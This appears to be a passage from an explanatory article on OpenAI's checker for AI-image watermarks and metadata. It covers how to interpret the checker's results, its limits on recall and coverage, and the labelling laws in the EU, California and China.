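The public page accepts an image, an audio file or a PDF. It checks images for OpenAI's C2PA metadata and for the SynthID watermark. OpenAI's developer guide, *Content provenance*, explains how to read the two separate results. In the guide's sample reply, the service found an image's metadata but not its watermark.

The table applies the guide's rules to three AI images and, for comparison, an ordinary photograph.

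| File | Signed metadata | SynthID | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original file from ChatGPT | Detected, with OpenAI as the issuer and possibly the model and time | Normally detected | OpenAI's tools made or processed the image |
| Screenshot of that image | Not detected, because the record is gone | Detected if the mark survived, otherwise not | The same if the mark is found, nothing if not |
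| Image from another company's model | Not detected, though the service may show who issued the record | Not detected | It didn't find OpenAI's marks |
| Photograph without metadata | Not detected | Not detected | It didn't find OpenAI's marks |

The third row applies even to an image from Google's Nano Banana, which also contains a SynthID watermark. OpenAI's checker looks for SynthID marks from OpenAI, so the user would need Google's detector to find Google's mark.

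A borderline watermark is also a problem. Google's method allows the decoder to give no verdict, but OpenAI's developer service returns only "detected" or "not detected". A picture with a faint trace of the mark presumably gets the same result as one with no trace.

OpenAI now describes a positive result more carefully. An earlier help page said that if the tool found either signal, "the image was generated by OpenAI tools". The current page says "generated by, or exported from" them, and the checker's own page refers to content "processed" by the company's tools. The newer wording also covers cases like the golf course hoax, where ChatGPT may only have edited an existing picture.

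### Why "nothing found" does not mean "real"

When the checker finds nothing, the result is as ambiguous as missing metadata, and the image may also predate the watermark. OpenAI said in May that the tool therefore gives no firm conclusion in these cases.

The checker's recall on fakes in general is

recall = share of fakes made with OpenAI's tools × share of those in which it still finds a mark

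Google's 99.98% is an estimate of the second factor only. If OpenAI's tools made 30% of the fakes someone receives, the checker can detect at most 30% of them, however good the decoder is.

The insurer in the earlier calculation had 10,000 receipts, of which 500 were fake. If 150 of the fakes came from ChatGPT with their marks intact, and the checker wrongly flagged 0.1% of the real receipts, it would find practically all 150 and flag about 10 real ones. That would make 94% of its flags correct, compared with 57% for the detector NPR in that calculation. But the checker would miss 350 fakes, while NPR would miss only 94 if the files were uncompressed. Among the receipts the checker didn't flag, 3.6% would be fake, compared with 5% before the check.

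For a picture that already looks suspicious, an empty result is even less reassuring. If half of such pictures are fake, about 41% of those that pass would still be fake. (The 30% and the false alarm rate are assumptions, since nobody has measured either for OpenAI's checker.)

The insurer could run both programs, because they fail for different reasons, but it would still have to find out what ChatGPT had done to a flagged receipt.

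### How experts judged the scheme

Few outside specialists seem to have published assessments of OpenAI's watermark. Most published criticism is about watermarks in general, and OpenAI and Google accept much of it.

In the September audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues, some signals survived uploading to social platforms. This is a little independent evidence of durability and supports OpenAI's decision to add a second signal, but the test was small. Wu and colleagues advise organisations to test whether the marks survive the compression, cropping and messaging apps that their own files go through. OpenAI's *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) concedes that "watermarks can degrade".

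Old watermarks could become another problem, because Google can update its decoder at any time but can't change the marks in pictures people have already saved. If someone finds a weakness in an old version of the watermark, the pictures that carry it will stay vulnerable. Gowal and colleagues therefore expect that decoders will need to recognise several generations of marks at once.

The scheme also depends on detectors that the companies control. An outsider can't inspect OpenAI's checker to see its threshold, and OpenAI limits how many checks an organisation can run. Gowal and colleagues warn that publishing the encoder or decoder would help attackers, so there is a security reason to keep such software private. But a journalist who wants to know whether a result is a false alarm has to trust the company that produced the result.

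A watermark shared by many companies would have some advantages over a separate one for each, such as fewer false alarms. Ten checkers with a false alarm rate of 0.1% each would together flag up to 1% of unmarked pictures. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as SynthID partners, but there is no shared checker yet. In May, OpenAI said it aimed to support checks across companies "in the upcoming months", yet according to its guide, its checker still doesn't detect other companies' images. Fact-checkers examining the golf course hoax therefore had to try both OpenAI's checker and Google's.

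Coverage is probably the most serious limit. Wu and colleagues point out that a watermark check identifies pictures only from participating generators. Open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers, are the hardest to cover because whoever runs the software decides whether to mark the results. One of them, Alibaba's Qwen-Image 2.1, accepts up to ten reference images and can edit selected parts of a picture, so a forger who avoids ChatGPT can still use a capable tool.

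Gowal and colleagues at Google write that SynthID has to be part of a set of tools, including C2PA, that all major companies and governments adopt. They don't present it as a solution to misinformation. For important decisions, Wu and colleagues also recommend authenticated records and independent confirmation.

### What the law requires

Watermarks and similar marks are no longer entirely voluntary. The table shows the main duties for companies that offer image generators in three jurisdictions.

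| Law | Main duty | Start |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Mark output so that software can recognise it as AI-made | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Hide a disclosure in the image, offer a visible one and provide a free checker | 2 August 2026 |
| China's labelling measures | Add a visible label in specified cases and a hidden one in the file's metadata | 1 September 2025 |

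The European duty requires marks that are effective and robust as far as is technically feasible, but it doesn't prescribe SynthID or any other product. It exempts tools that only help with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's material. Article 50(4) separately requires those who use AI professionally to disclose deepfakes, with lighter rules for obvious art and satire. This second duty doesn't apply to someone who makes a fake picture for purely private purposes.

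The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the later deadline of 2 December in July, to give companies time to adapt. That deadline applied to Images 2.0, which had been available since April. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a system that reaches the market on or after 2 August has no grace period. That would include Images 2.5 if regulators treat it as a new system and not as an update to ChatGPT. The later deadline has now passed too, and the difference had little practical effect on images because OpenAI had been adding both marks since May.

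FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, says violations of Article 50 can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It adds that companies don't have to label content they published before the rules applied, so older unmarked images will remain in circulation.

A voluntary code of practice gives more detail. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) explains that one section covers marking by companies that provide AI systems, and the other covers visible labels from organisations that use them. The European Commission published the code on 10 June. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the Commission published guidelines on applying Article 50 on 20 July.

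The European Commission (2026) counted 266 signatories by 18 November. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft signed the section on marking, but xAI, ByteDance and Midjourney are not on the list. Those three still have to obey the law where it applies to them.

Signing the code has limited legal effect. The European Commission's *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) says that enforcement against signatories will focus on whether they keep to the code. But the July regulation says that such codes don't create a presumption that a company has complied with the law.

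OpenAI links only some of its measures to the European rules. In May it said SynthID would make the marks on images more resilient, but gave no legal reason for adding it. In June it endorsed the code and promised to comply with the AI Act's requirements. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published on 31 July, links its commitments under the code to the planned extension to other kinds of content, including text. OpenAI was most explicit on 5 October, when it said it was extending the work to text in the EU "to comply with the EU AI Act". OpenAI's *EU AI Act* guidance also offers the marks and the checker to business customers who have duties of their own.

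OpenAI's system matches California's law more closely. That law applies to generators with more than a million monthly users and requires a free public checker that other software can also use. OpenAI gave developers access on 31 July, two days before the law's start date of 2 August, which a 2025 amendment had moved from 1 January. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention California, and the European duty also began on 2 August, so the timing alone doesn't show which law, if either, influenced OpenAI.

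The same amendment addresses two of the gaps critics point out. From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must look for standard provenance data, show users what they find and not knowingly strip it. Websites that host AI models for download must not knowingly offer generators that don't add the required hidden disclosures. This could reduce the number of such models available in California, though it can't remove copies people have already downloaded.

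China's rules came into force first and give social platforms a larger role. Wu and colleagues note that the rules cover services that distribute AI content as well as those that generate it. Platforms must sort posts into confirmed, possible and suspected AI content, depending on whether they find a hidden label, a declaration by the user or only traces of AI generation. An image that has lost its label can still carry a warning, but the "suspected" category depends on the platform's detection and can include real photographs. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so the duties on generators fall mainly on Chinese ones such as ByteDance's Seedream.
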